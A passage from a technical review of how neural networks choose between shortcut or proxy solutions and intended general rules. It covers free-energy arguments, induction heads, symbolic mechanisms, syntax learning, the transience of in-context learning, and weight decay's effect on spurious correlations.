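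The result changes if some examples conflict with the proxy. A network can still use the proxy, but it also has to store the exceptions, and each one adds 0.05 to the total. The table gives the totals when 1% of the examples conflict.

| Examples | Memorise everything | Proxy, no conflicts | Proxy plus stored exceptions | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 20.1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 20.5 | 50 |
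| 10,000 | 500 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 70 | 50 |

In this model, the intended rule becomes the simplest solution once the network would otherwise have to store more than 600 exceptions. That takes more than 60,000 training examples if 1% are exceptions, or more than 6,000 if 10% are. Adding ordinary examples, however many, doesn't have this effect.

### The free-energy formula

Bayesian statistics offers a more general way to make the same comparison. It gives every possible set of weights a probability based on how well it fits the data, then adds up the probability in a whole region of similar solutions. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of that total, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. In singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, the approximation for large n is

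F ≈ nL + k log n

Here L is the average loss per example of the best solution in the region, and k measures the region's complexity. k is higher when more weights need precise values for a good fit. For ordinary statistical models, k is half the number of parameters.

Memorising does worse in this comparison when n is large. A table of answers to the first 1,000 examples gets later ones wrong, so its nL term grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds k log n, however large k is. If the table expands to include the new examples, more weights need precise values, so k grows instead.

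When two general rules both fit the data perfectly, L is zero for each and only k matters. If the proxy has k = 10 and the intended rule has k = 15, the proxy's free energy is lower by 5 log n, which is 34.5 with 1,000 examples and 69.1 with a million. More ordinary data therefore strengthens the preference for the proxy, whereas the proxy's lead in the cost table was constant.

A small rate of conflicting examples is enough to reverse this. Suppose the proxy is wrong on one example in 1,000 and the network's confidence matches that error rate. The loss is then about 0.0079 per example, and nL overtakes 5 log n at around 5,400 examples, which include only about five conflicts. A network that also stores the exceptions could keep the proxy for longer, because stored exceptions add to k and not to L. These numbers are illustrative as well. Gradient descent doesn't choose solutions in proportion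 to their Bayesian probability, so the formula predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than the dataset size at which it appears.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar formula, which adds a fixed penalty for the model to n times its misfit per example. The networks classified handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digits were coloured, and colour predicted the answer less reliably than shape but was easier to learn. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more, as the formula predicts for a proxy that makes errors.

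In another version, each image also had a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the training labels better than shape did, but a network had to learn many separate patterns to use them. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the dataset grew. More data can therefore also move a network away from the intended feature if another feature predicts the label better, as the surgical ink does in D'Amour and colleagues' example.

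Across all of Marty and colleagues' configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They based the predictions on measurements of how quickly networks learned each feature when nothing else predicted the label, rather than deriving them from first principles. Their theory also treats the features as separate options, whereas the networks shifted gradually from one to the other.

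### Varied positions

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a case in which the variety of the training data determines which solution a network learns, even with unlimited data. Each input is a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. A trigger token appears twice in the sequence, and the network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is the same as the one after the first. The intended solution is an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

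In each training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, ℓ, equals the number between the first pair and the second trigger. This makes a positional shortcut possible. If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5, so the network can copy position 5 without finding the first trigger. The separating test uses sequences with unequal gaps, where the answer is at a different position.

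If the training data mix several values of ℓ, with probability q for each, the result depends on what Kawata and colleagues call the max-sum ratio:

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of all values of q/ℓ)

R is 1 when there is only one length, 0.27 when ℓ is equally likely to be any length from 3 to 8, and 0.20 when the range is 10 to 15. The network provably learns an induction head that works for all gaps if R is below one threshold, and provably fails on some unequal gaps if R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens.

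The ratio comes from how each solution builds up during training. Each sequence strengthens the shortcut, a link between the position of the second trigger and the position of the answer. This link is different for each length ℓ, so a mixture of lengths divides the shortcut into many weak links. The rule "find the token that followed this trigger" is the same for every length, so sequences of all lengths strengthen it. However, that strength is divided among the trigger tokens, so having more of them makes the shortcut harder to avoid. Each sequence's contribution is roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, so short sequences count for more.

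The theorem holds when the network trains on the whole distribution, as if it had infinitely many sequences, so adding a million more with the same ℓ would change nothing. Longer sequences lower R, but the computing they need grows with the square of their length. For three trigger tokens, the mixture that brings R down to 1/3 with the least computing uses lengths 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

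The proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives the identity of the previous token as part of its input and updates each of its two weight matrices once, with a large step. Kawata and colleagues also ran experiments with this network, using 8,192 training sequences in every condition. Accuracy on unequal gaps tended to rise as they increased the maximum length. A three-layer transformer trained in the usual way with AdamW showed the same pattern with a more gradual transition, so the effect does not depend on the simplified training.

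### Varied symbols

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the symbols instead of their positions. Their networks saw a three-symbol example of the pattern ABA or ABB, then the first two symbols of a new sequence, which they had to complete using the same pattern. To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the symbols, Li and Webb shifted its activations at the third symbol by the average difference between ABA and ABB inputs. They then measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

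With 10,000 possible symbols, the flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. This alone is weak evidence about proxies, because the networks trained on few examples had only memorised them and also failed on ordinary new sequences.

The effect of vocabulary size is more informative because Li and Webb used 2 million distinct training sequences at every size. When the networks first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 0% with 50 symbols, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 symbols, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%, although the extra patterns were also longer.

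Li and Webb then deliberately introduced a proxy. In the most extreme condition, half the symbols appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B, so a network could identify the pattern from the third symbol alone, without comparing it with the first two. To test whether networks relied on this proxy, they swapped the roles. Accuracy on ordinary new sequences was near its maximum whatever the share of symbols with fixed roles, but networks trained in the extreme condition with 100 symbols failed the reversed test. Networks trained with larger vocabularies passed it, even though the proxy also fitted all of their training examples.

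A possible reason is that this proxy has to store the role of every symbol, so it needs 100 entries for the small vocabulary and 20,000 for the largest, regardless of the number of training sequences. Comparing symbols needs the same amount of storage for both vocabularies. This explanation is tentative because Li and Webb trained without weight decay, so any preference for the solution that needs less storage must have come from something else in training. A large vocabulary was also not always enough. In a second task, which required linking names to attributes, fixed roles lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44% despite a vocabulary of about 20,000.

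Longer training could also lead a network to replace the proxy. With 50 or 100 symbols, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. This resembles grokking, except that both solutions pass a held-out test, so the change doesn't show up in test accuracy. Network size affected the delay. With 50 symbols, a 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first reached 95% accuracy, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer transformer took longer to solve the task but already had a flip rate of 96% when it did.

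### What conflicting examples add

When a shortcut works on most of the data, a classifier soon fits those examples confidently, so their loss and gradients become small. More examples of the same kind then add little to training. The examples that conflict with the shortcut still have a large loss, which the network can reduce either by memorising them or by learning the core feature. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes memorising as the usual outcome for standard classifiers.

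In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that larger networks could learn the core feature when the shortcut was usually right, while smaller ones mostly kept using the shortcut. They trained transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even (the core feature). The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Every training set had 16,384 examples, and the sets differed only in how often the shortcut was right. A run counted as a success if, at any check during training, the network correctly answered all 2,048 test sequences on which the shortcut was wrong.

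| Shortcut right in training | Successes, one layer and one head | Successes, two layers and two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The smaller network did worse as the shortcut became more reliable, as one might expect. The larger one did best with 90% and about 1,640 conflicting examples, and never succeeded with 50%, where the shortcut says nothing about the answer. Chou and Hoang suggest that fitting the easy examples first leaves the conflicting ones with most of the influence on training. At 90%, the gradient from the conflicting examples was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the others in the two-layer networks. (Such gradients also matter for the effect of the learning rate, covered later.)

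This can't be the whole explanation. When one example in ten conflicts, the two groups cancel out at a gradient ratio of exactly 9. The one-layer networks had a ratio of 8.8 with almost exactly opposite gradients, and they kept using the shortcut. Chou and Hoang present their evidence as correlational. Success was also sometimes brief. With weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded at some point in the 90% condition, but 15 of them later went back to near-shortcut performance.

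Large pretrained models can still fail when few training examples conflict with a shortcut. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (2026) tested a Llama and a Gemma model on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with capitalisation as the shortcut. When the shortcut ratio in training rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

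A training example can also count against a shortcut without supporting the opposite answer. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. The better responses tend to be longer, so models can learn to favour length. A tie between a long and a short response of equal quality is evidence against preferring either length. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), earlier work that year traced reliance on such features to averages and correlations in the whole population of pairs, which collecting more pairs from that population would not change. Training on ties reduced this reliance overall.

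## Weight decay between two general rules: the effect of depth and of which layers are penalised

When two general rules both fit the training data, weight decay tends to favour the one that needs smaller weights. The size of the weights a rule needs also depends on the network, so the same weight decay can favour one rule in a shallow network and the other in a deeper one.

### Counting parentheses or nesting them

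Li and colleagues trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. A test to distinguish the rules used 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule.

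| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | training |
| ((() | false | false | training |
|)( | true | false | separating test |
| )(() | true | false | separating test |

The test counts "false" as the right answer, so a network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% and one that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and λ of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, from five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, for a total of 270 networks. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary held-out strings. The number of heads made no significant difference, so there are effectively 30 runs for each depth and λ.

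| Layers | Without decay | With decay | Scored exactly 0% | Scored 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 30 counted, 18 went by the first symbol | all 60 counted | 61 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| 2 | tended towards nesting | nested more reliably, including all 30 at λ = 0.01 | 0 of 90 | 15 of 90 |
| 3 | very mixed | shifted towards counting | 5 of 90 | 13 of 90 |

Non-zero decay favoured counting in networks with one or three layers and nesting in networks with two. Li and colleagues conclude that decay pushes networks towards consistent rules, but that which rule is simplest depends on the other settings. Tuning λ on ordinary held-out strings would not reveal these differences.

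The number of steps each rule requires plausibly explains part of the depth effect. To count, a network only needs the totals at the end of the string. To check nesting, it needs the running balance at every position and then has to check whether any balance was negative. That naturally takes two steps, with one layer for each, and no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward, which suits a running balance. Every LSTM scored above 60% on the separating test. But the number of steps doesn't explain why decay favours counting again with three layers, which are more than enough for either rule.

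Most of the "nesting" networks also followed that rule only approximately. They clustered around 90% of strings rejected in the separating test, and only three of the 270 transformers rejected every string. With all settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data commonly moved the score by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

### The first-symbol networks

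The 18 one-layer networks that neither counted nor nested answered "true" on the separating test whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis. They can't have relied on this heuristic alone for ordinary strings, because it gets every true string right but only half of the false ones. That would give 75% accuracy, and these networks had at least 99%.

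Li and colleagues propose that the heuristic comes from a circuit that helped early in training and that the network later learned to override on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier scored near 55% for a period, and their answers at checkpoints saved during those periods followed the first symbol. The heuristic also survived to the end of training only in networks without weight decay, as one would expect if decay removes circuits that no longer help.

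A simpler explanation fits the same behaviour. The network may answer "true" only if the counts match and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. This combined rule fits every training string, because a properly nested string always starts with an opening parenthesis. On the separating test the counts always match, so the first symbol alone would decide the answer and there would be nothing to overrule. The first-symbol check would be redundant in training, so the loss would depend little on its weights and weight decay could shrink them.

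On either reading, it is surprising that λ = 0.001 was enough. The learning rate was 0.0001 and each network saw a million strings, so training took at most a million steps. If decay works as in PyTorch's version of AdamW, each step at this λ removes one ten-millionth of a weight. A weight that gets no gradient from the loss would then shrink by less than 10% over the whole run. Coupled L2 with Adam shrinks such weights much faster. When the penalty is a weight's only gradient, Adam rescales it so that the weight moves by roughly 0.0001 per step, and a weight of 0.1 would vanish in about 1,000 steps at either value of λ. Coupled L2 can therefore easily explain the removal of a leftover circuit, which is hard to explain with decoupled decay alone.

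If the goal was to learn the nesting rule, weight decay made the one-layer networks worse. Most of those trained without it at least rejected strings that start with a closing parenthesis, while those trained with it accepted badly nested strings of every kind.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Accuracy on ordinary strings could not reveal which rule a network had learned, so Li and colleagues tested whether its internal activity on those strings could. Each network gives its answer at an end-of-string marker, and they recorded which positions the attention heads read from at that marker. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened up to and including that position. For example, the third position in ())( is a violation. They counted a head as tracking the nesting structure if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least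 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both.

No one-layer network had a tracking head, and in deeper networks none appeared in the first layer. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a tracking head scored above 50% on the separating test. But 32% of the networks that scored above 50% had no tracking head.

Depth and λ also predict which rule a network learns, so Li and colleagues tested how much attention adds to the prediction. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing at random would score 0.5.

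| Information used | New runs at familiar settings | Runs at an unseen combination of depth and λ |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and λ | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already run separating tests on networks with the same settings, the settings predict which rule a network learned better than its attention patterns do. At new settings, the attention patterns are still somewhat useful but the settings are almost useless, which is another sign that the effect of λ does not carry over from one depth to the next.

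An attention pattern can predict which rule a network follows without causing the network to follow it. Some tracking heads always attended to violations. A more common kind, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, attended to violations only when the last position was a violation, and otherwise attended to the rest of the string. When the researchers flattened the attention of every head, networks whose heads had attended to violations on the test strings became worse at nesting. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at it, so those heads had hindered the rule they predicted. Sign-matching heads were also more common in networks trained with decay, so they are unlikely to be leftovers that decay failed to remove.

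### Forming English questions

A network that learns to turn statements into questions could also learn either of two rules. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the sentence-structure rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn "The dog will chase the cats that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cats that can swim?" But for "The dog that can't swim will bark", the word-order rule produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?", and the sentence-structure rule produces "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" Researchers train networks on sentences where the rules agree and test them on sentences where the rules differ.

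*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers strongly prefer the word-order rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues attributed such results partly to stopping training too soon. Earlier researchers had stopped when accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences levelled off. At that point, the networks that Murty and colleagues trained averaged under 40% on the separating test for questions, but after 300,000 steps they averaged around 80%. The training loss had been flat since about step 10,000. As with the late change in Li and Webb's networks, the switch was not visible in ordinary test accuracy.

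Depth also mattered when Murty and colleagues trained networks of two to ten layers, with ten seeds each. Most seeds at intermediate depths eventually passed 80% on the separating test, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. All depths reached similar training losses, so the networks that failed the test had still fit the training data. The weight norm grew at every depth and did not distinguish the successful depths from the others. The late switch therefore differs from the one in modular addition, where the norm falls as the general circuit takes over. A better predictor of success was how closely a tree-structured computation could reproduce the network's internal one.

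The loss function also changes the outcome. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five training objectives on the same kind of data. Networks trained to predict every word of the statement and the question averaged about 75% on the separating test over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. Networks whose loss covered only the question, or only the choice of auxiliary, mostly failed the test, and changing their depth, width or number of heads did not close the gap. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that sentence structure is more useful to a network that models whole sentences than to one that only has to choose a verb.

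They checked this idea on a simpler task, verb agreement, by scoring grammars on their simplicity and their fit to the training sentences. With 120 sentence types, a grammar based on phrase structure had 38 rules and a word-by-word grammar had 63. The phrase-structure grammar scored higher (a log probability of −1,006 against −1,235), and transformers trained on these sentences followed the structural rule. With only 12 sentence types, a cruder grammar that let any kind of word follow any other scored higher than both, and the transformers followed neither agreement rule more often than the other. This agrees with Li and colleagues' view that no rule is simplest in every setting. But a grammar's length isn't the same as the size of a network's weights, so the result doesn't predict what weight decay would do.

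A network can also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. At step 15,000, a network that scored 30% on the separating test contained one set of heads that scored 100% and another that scored 0% but still answered ordinary questions perfectly. In networks of the standard size, both sets remained detectable for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the structural rule. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule to the original 100,000, they found no word-order set in 128 versions of the search. The conflicting examples thus seem to have prevented that set from forming.

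Training examples that conflict with neither rule can also affect which one a network learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis varied the statements that the network had to copy as a second training task. Copying a statement gives no evidence about which verb to move. But all 50 seeds failed to learn the structural rule when none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as "The dog that can't swim will bark" does. When all of them had such a clause, most seeds learned the rule.

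When the training data mixed the two kinds of sentence, runs with identical settings learned different rules. Stable runs ended at either 0% or 100% on the separating test, while others swung between the rules until the end of training. Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five, networks applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, nearly all runs settled on one general rule. When only 1% of the copied sentences had the interrupting clause, more variety led to the word-order rule instead. Variety therefore determined whether networks learned a general rule, while the proportions of the sentence types determined which one they learned.

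None of this work was designed to compare values of λ, but it does show that a network can learn the structural rule without weight decay. Li and colleagues analysed 79 question-forming networks trained with λ = 0 and differing essentially only in their seeds. Their figures imply that about 53 of these networks scored above 50% on the separating test. Attention patterns again predicted the score somewhat. Of the 59 networks with an early head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on ordinary sentences, 76% scored above 50%. Disabling those heads changed the average score by less than one percentage point, so here the pattern neither helped nor hindered the networks in applying the rule.

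### Reading the answer from the prompt or recalling it

In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to answer a question, without changing the weights. The alternative, in-weights learning, is to recall an answer stored in the weights. A model can fit some training data either way, and in 2023 researchers found that weight decay affects which strategy lasts.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, drawn differently. Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or remember it. To distinguish these strategies, one test gave the characters new labels,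 0 and 1, which the network could learn only from the prompt. Another left the ninth image's character out of the prompt, so the network had to recall its label from training.

Without regularisation, the networks first learned to read labels from the prompt (in-context learning), then lost this ability over as many as 50 million steps while the training loss continued to fall. Making the network deeper did not prevent this decline. With moderate coupled L2 on all the weights, in-context learning did not decline for as long as training ran, and recall faded instead. Above a strength of 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and recall never developed, which suggests that the penalty was too strong for the network to maintain any good solution.

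Singh and colleagues inferred that reading from the prompt needs a smaller weight norm than storing the labels. They then applied decay to one type of layer at a time. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research had found that they store much of the information a language model has learned. In-context learning lasted better when decay was applied only to the feed-forward layers or only to the layers that encode the images, but it still faded when decay was applied only to the attention layers.

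This is the most direct evidence that the choice of layers to penalise can matter as much as the choice of λ, but it comes from two seeds per setting. Moderate L2 also left the networks with little or no recall, which is a drawback if the designer wants both abilities, as developers of language models do. The researchers found no way to keep both in the long run and could only suggest stopping training at the right moment.

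Recall can have an advantage that grows with training even when there is no decay. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, analyse a model that uses whichever strategy has the lower expected error on each input. After N sightings of an item with C possible labels, the best achievable recall has an excess loss of about

((C − 1)/2) × (log N)/N

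With ten labels, this is about 1.04 after ten sightings and 0.03 after 1,000. The error from reading the prompt can't fall below a certain level, because attention always gives some weight to irrelevant examples. Reading the prompt therefore works better for rare items and recall works better for frequent ones, and rare items become frequent as training continues. Chan and colleagues also found cases in which in-context learning persisted when both strategies could do equally well, so the theory doesn't imply that in-context learning must fade. In a test on Gemini Nano, a real language model, fine-tuning the model to memorise certain data could reduce its in-context learning.

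### When a penalty on attention makes in-context learning fade

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, appear to contradict the results on L2, because in their model regularisation is what destroys in-context learning. The task is similar but has only two labels. Attention finds the matching item in the prompt and adds an amount w to the score of the right label. Separately, a feed-forward network recalls the item's label and adds its own amount. Once attention works well, the loss is approximately

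M × e⁻ʷ + (λ/2)w²

where M measures how much loss recall alone would leave. It is 1 when the feed-forward network has stored nothing and falls towards zero as it memorises. The penalty here applies only to w.

Setting the derivative to zero gives w × eʷ = M/λ. With λ = 0.001, the best value of w falls as memorisation proceeds:

| M | Best value of w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 |
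| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

At first, the network solves the task almost entirely through attention. This slows memorisation, because the gradient that drives it contains the factor e⁻ʷ, about 0.005 when w is 5.2. But memorisation continues, unpenalised. As recall improves, it leaves less loss for attention to remove, so the penalty shrinks w and in-context learning fades. Without a penalty, w keeps growing and in-context learning persists. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same fading in a full one-layer transformer when they regularised attention more heavily than the feed-forward part.

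The two sets of results are consistent if each circuit in the earlier example, where two circuits share a total score of 10, has its own penalty strength. If attention contributes w, recall contributes m, and the penalty is (a/2)w² + (b/2)m², then the penalty is smallest when w = 10b/(a + b).

| Where decay applies | a | b | From attention | From recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
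| Feed-forward layers only | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Both, with recall needing more weight | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The values are illustrative, but they reproduce the observed pattern. In-context learning faded when decay was applied to attention alone, both in Nguyen and Reddy's model and in the networks that Singh and colleagues trained in 2023. Decay on the feed-forward layers alone protected it. Equal decay on all weights favours whichever strategy needs less weight. With thousands of images to store, that strategy was apparently reading from the prompt. Nguyen and Reddy remark that one global penalty affects different circuits in ways that are hard to separate.

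The remaining difference is that, without regularisation, in-context learning faded in the 2023 experiments but would persist in Nguyen and Reddy's model. The tasks may explain this. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the prompt contains an exact copy of the item, so attention can match it almost perfectly. The 2023 networks had to match different drawings of the same character, which leaves some error that recall can avoid. Their two strategies may also have competed for space in the activations that pass between layers, since wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model rules out this competition because it adds the two contributions independently.

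Nguyen and Reddy's model also suggests why seeds can divide so sharply between strategies. In-context learning appears only if attention develops before the feed-forward network has memorised the items. The time attention needs depends exponentially on its starting strength, so lowering that strength by 1 multiplies the time by about 2.7. Across about 250 seeds, with nearly 10,000 items to memorise, the transformers either learned to read the prompt fairly early or never did. The feed-forward network could eventually have stored all the items, so the outcome depended on relative speed rather than a lack of capacity.

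### Strategies that share a circuit

Penalising one type of layer can favour one strategy only if the two strategies use different layers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which the two strategies largely share layers. The networks had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a third to label, all showing characters from a set of 12,800.

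In-context learning again appeared and then faded, but this time a hybrid strategy replaced it, not pure recall. The network had learned in training which label belonged to the character, but could output that label only if it appeared in the prompt, next to either image. To separate the strategies, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that uses in-context learning outputs the swapped label, and one that uses the hybrid outputs the label from training. As training continued, the networks moved from the swapped label to the label from training.

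This switch happened in the first layer. Its heads had been attaching each image's identity to the label that followed it, as in an induction head, but later attended to the label itself. The second layer hardly changed. In both strategies, its heads find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output. Replacing the second layer's weights at earlier checkpoints with those from the end of training barely changed the network's behaviour at any checkpoint after the initial learning phase.

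The slow hybrid strategy also helped the fast one, in-context learning, to develop. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress when they started from random weights. They learned quickly when their second layer was fixed at the weights of a network that had finished training with the hybrid strategy. But if a network had first fully learned the hybrid from data that permitted only that strategy, in-context learning did not emerge on data that allowed both.

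Singh and colleagues summarise these relations in a small model. Vectors b and c stand for the shared parts, a for the part that only in-context learning needs, and d for the part that only the hybrid needs. An asterisk marks the correct value of a vector. The loss is

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all of its parts are right. The last term penalises keeping both a and d. If μ is above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, which only the hybrid can remove. In the simulation, a had 20 entries and d had 160, which made d slower to learn. With μ = 0.1, a developed first and then shrank to zero as d replaced it. With μ = 0, whichever strategy developed first stayed.

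According to the model, in-context learning should last if reading the prompt is as accurate as the hybrid. Singh and colleagues made it as accurate by putting an exact copy of the final image in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks, and it showed no sign of fading within the length of the runs in 12-layer networks like those from 2023. The labels and the number of characters did not change, and both strategies still fitted the data.

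This limits what layer-specific decay can do. In the 2023 networks, it could target stored labels because much of that storage was apparently in the feed-forward and image-encoding layers. In a network with only attention layers, the heads that read the prompt also store the labels, so decay on the second layer would weaken both strategies. The strategies differ in the first layer, but both need it, and these experiments don't show which one decay there would favour.

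## Weight decay and shortcuts in image and text classifiers

Photographs of water birds usually show water, but a few show land. As with the cows photographed on a beach, a network can fit all the photographs by using the background and memorising the exceptions. Weight decay affects these two parts differently because a strong, simple shortcut needs little weight, while each memorised exception needs extra weight.

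### How exceptions change what a penalty favours

A small linear model shows both effects. Suppose a core feature has size 1, a shortcut has size 3, and both have the same sign as the label, which is +1 or −1. Each training example also has a private input of size 1 that no other example shares. This input stands for the details that let a large network recognise a single picture.

If the shortcut has no exceptions, this is essentially the earlier two-weight model, with the shortcut input three times the size of the other. With the smallest weights that fit the data, the shortcut contributes 0.9 of the output.

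Now suppose the shortcut has the wrong sign on 50 of 1,000 examples. A model that uses only the shortcut is off by 2 on each of these, so correcting them takes a weight of 2 on each example's private input. These 50 weights add 200 to the sum of squared weights, and the shortcut's own weight of 1/3 adds 0.11, for a total of 200.11. The total for the core feature is 1, so a weak penalty now favours the core feature.

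A strong penalty reverses this, because the model no longer has to fit every example. Suppose it minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. With n examples, a share q of them exceptions, let c = 1 − 2q and μ = λ + 1/n. The contributions to the output are then

shortcut = 9cμ / (9(1 − c²) + 10μ + μ²)

core = (1 − c × shortcut) / (1 + μ)

For 1,000 examples, this gives:

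| λ | Core, no exceptions | Shortcut, no exceptions | Core, 5% exceptions | Shortcut, 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

On a new exception, the shortcut points to the wrong answer, so the model misclassifies it when the shortcut contributes more than the core feature. When 5% of the training examples are exceptions, this happens above about λ = 0.24. The shortcut fits the 950 training examples that aren't exceptions with very little weight. At high λ, the 50 exceptions add too little to the average error to justify the larger weight that the core feature needs.

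Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that linear regression with many inputs follows a similar curve. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they combine the background of one image with an unrelated object and check whether the output still follows the first image's label. When there are more examples than inputs, reliance is zero on average at λ = 0. It rises with λ, then fades when λ is large enough to shrink all outputs. They also show that, with enough data and under some conditions on the inputs, the λ with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning λ on ordinary held-out data would therefore increase the model's use of the shortcut.

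Their two-layer neural networks relied on the shortcut even with λ close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a model whose first layer is random and fixed. When that layer is very wide, the model behaves like a linear one with an additional penalty, much as the private inputs above add 1/n to λ. In one example the additional penalty was about 0.05, which was enough to make the model rely on the shortcut. When the first layer was closer to linear, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly relied on the shortcut.

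The small model also assumes a flawless core feature, but in real photographs the bird may be blurred or partly hidden. If judging by the bird fails on 100 of 1,000 training pictures and judging by the background fails on 50, using the background leaves fewer pictures to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large models tend towards whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples. They simulated 3,000 examples with a noisy core feature and a much clearer shortcut that was right 90% of the time. They measured each model's worst-group error, which is its error on the combination of label and shortcut where it does worst. This was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for very large models. Large models no longer did worse than small ones when the researchers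 replaced the shortcut with noise, or when the shortcut was right only half the time.

### Strong penalties and training on the worst group

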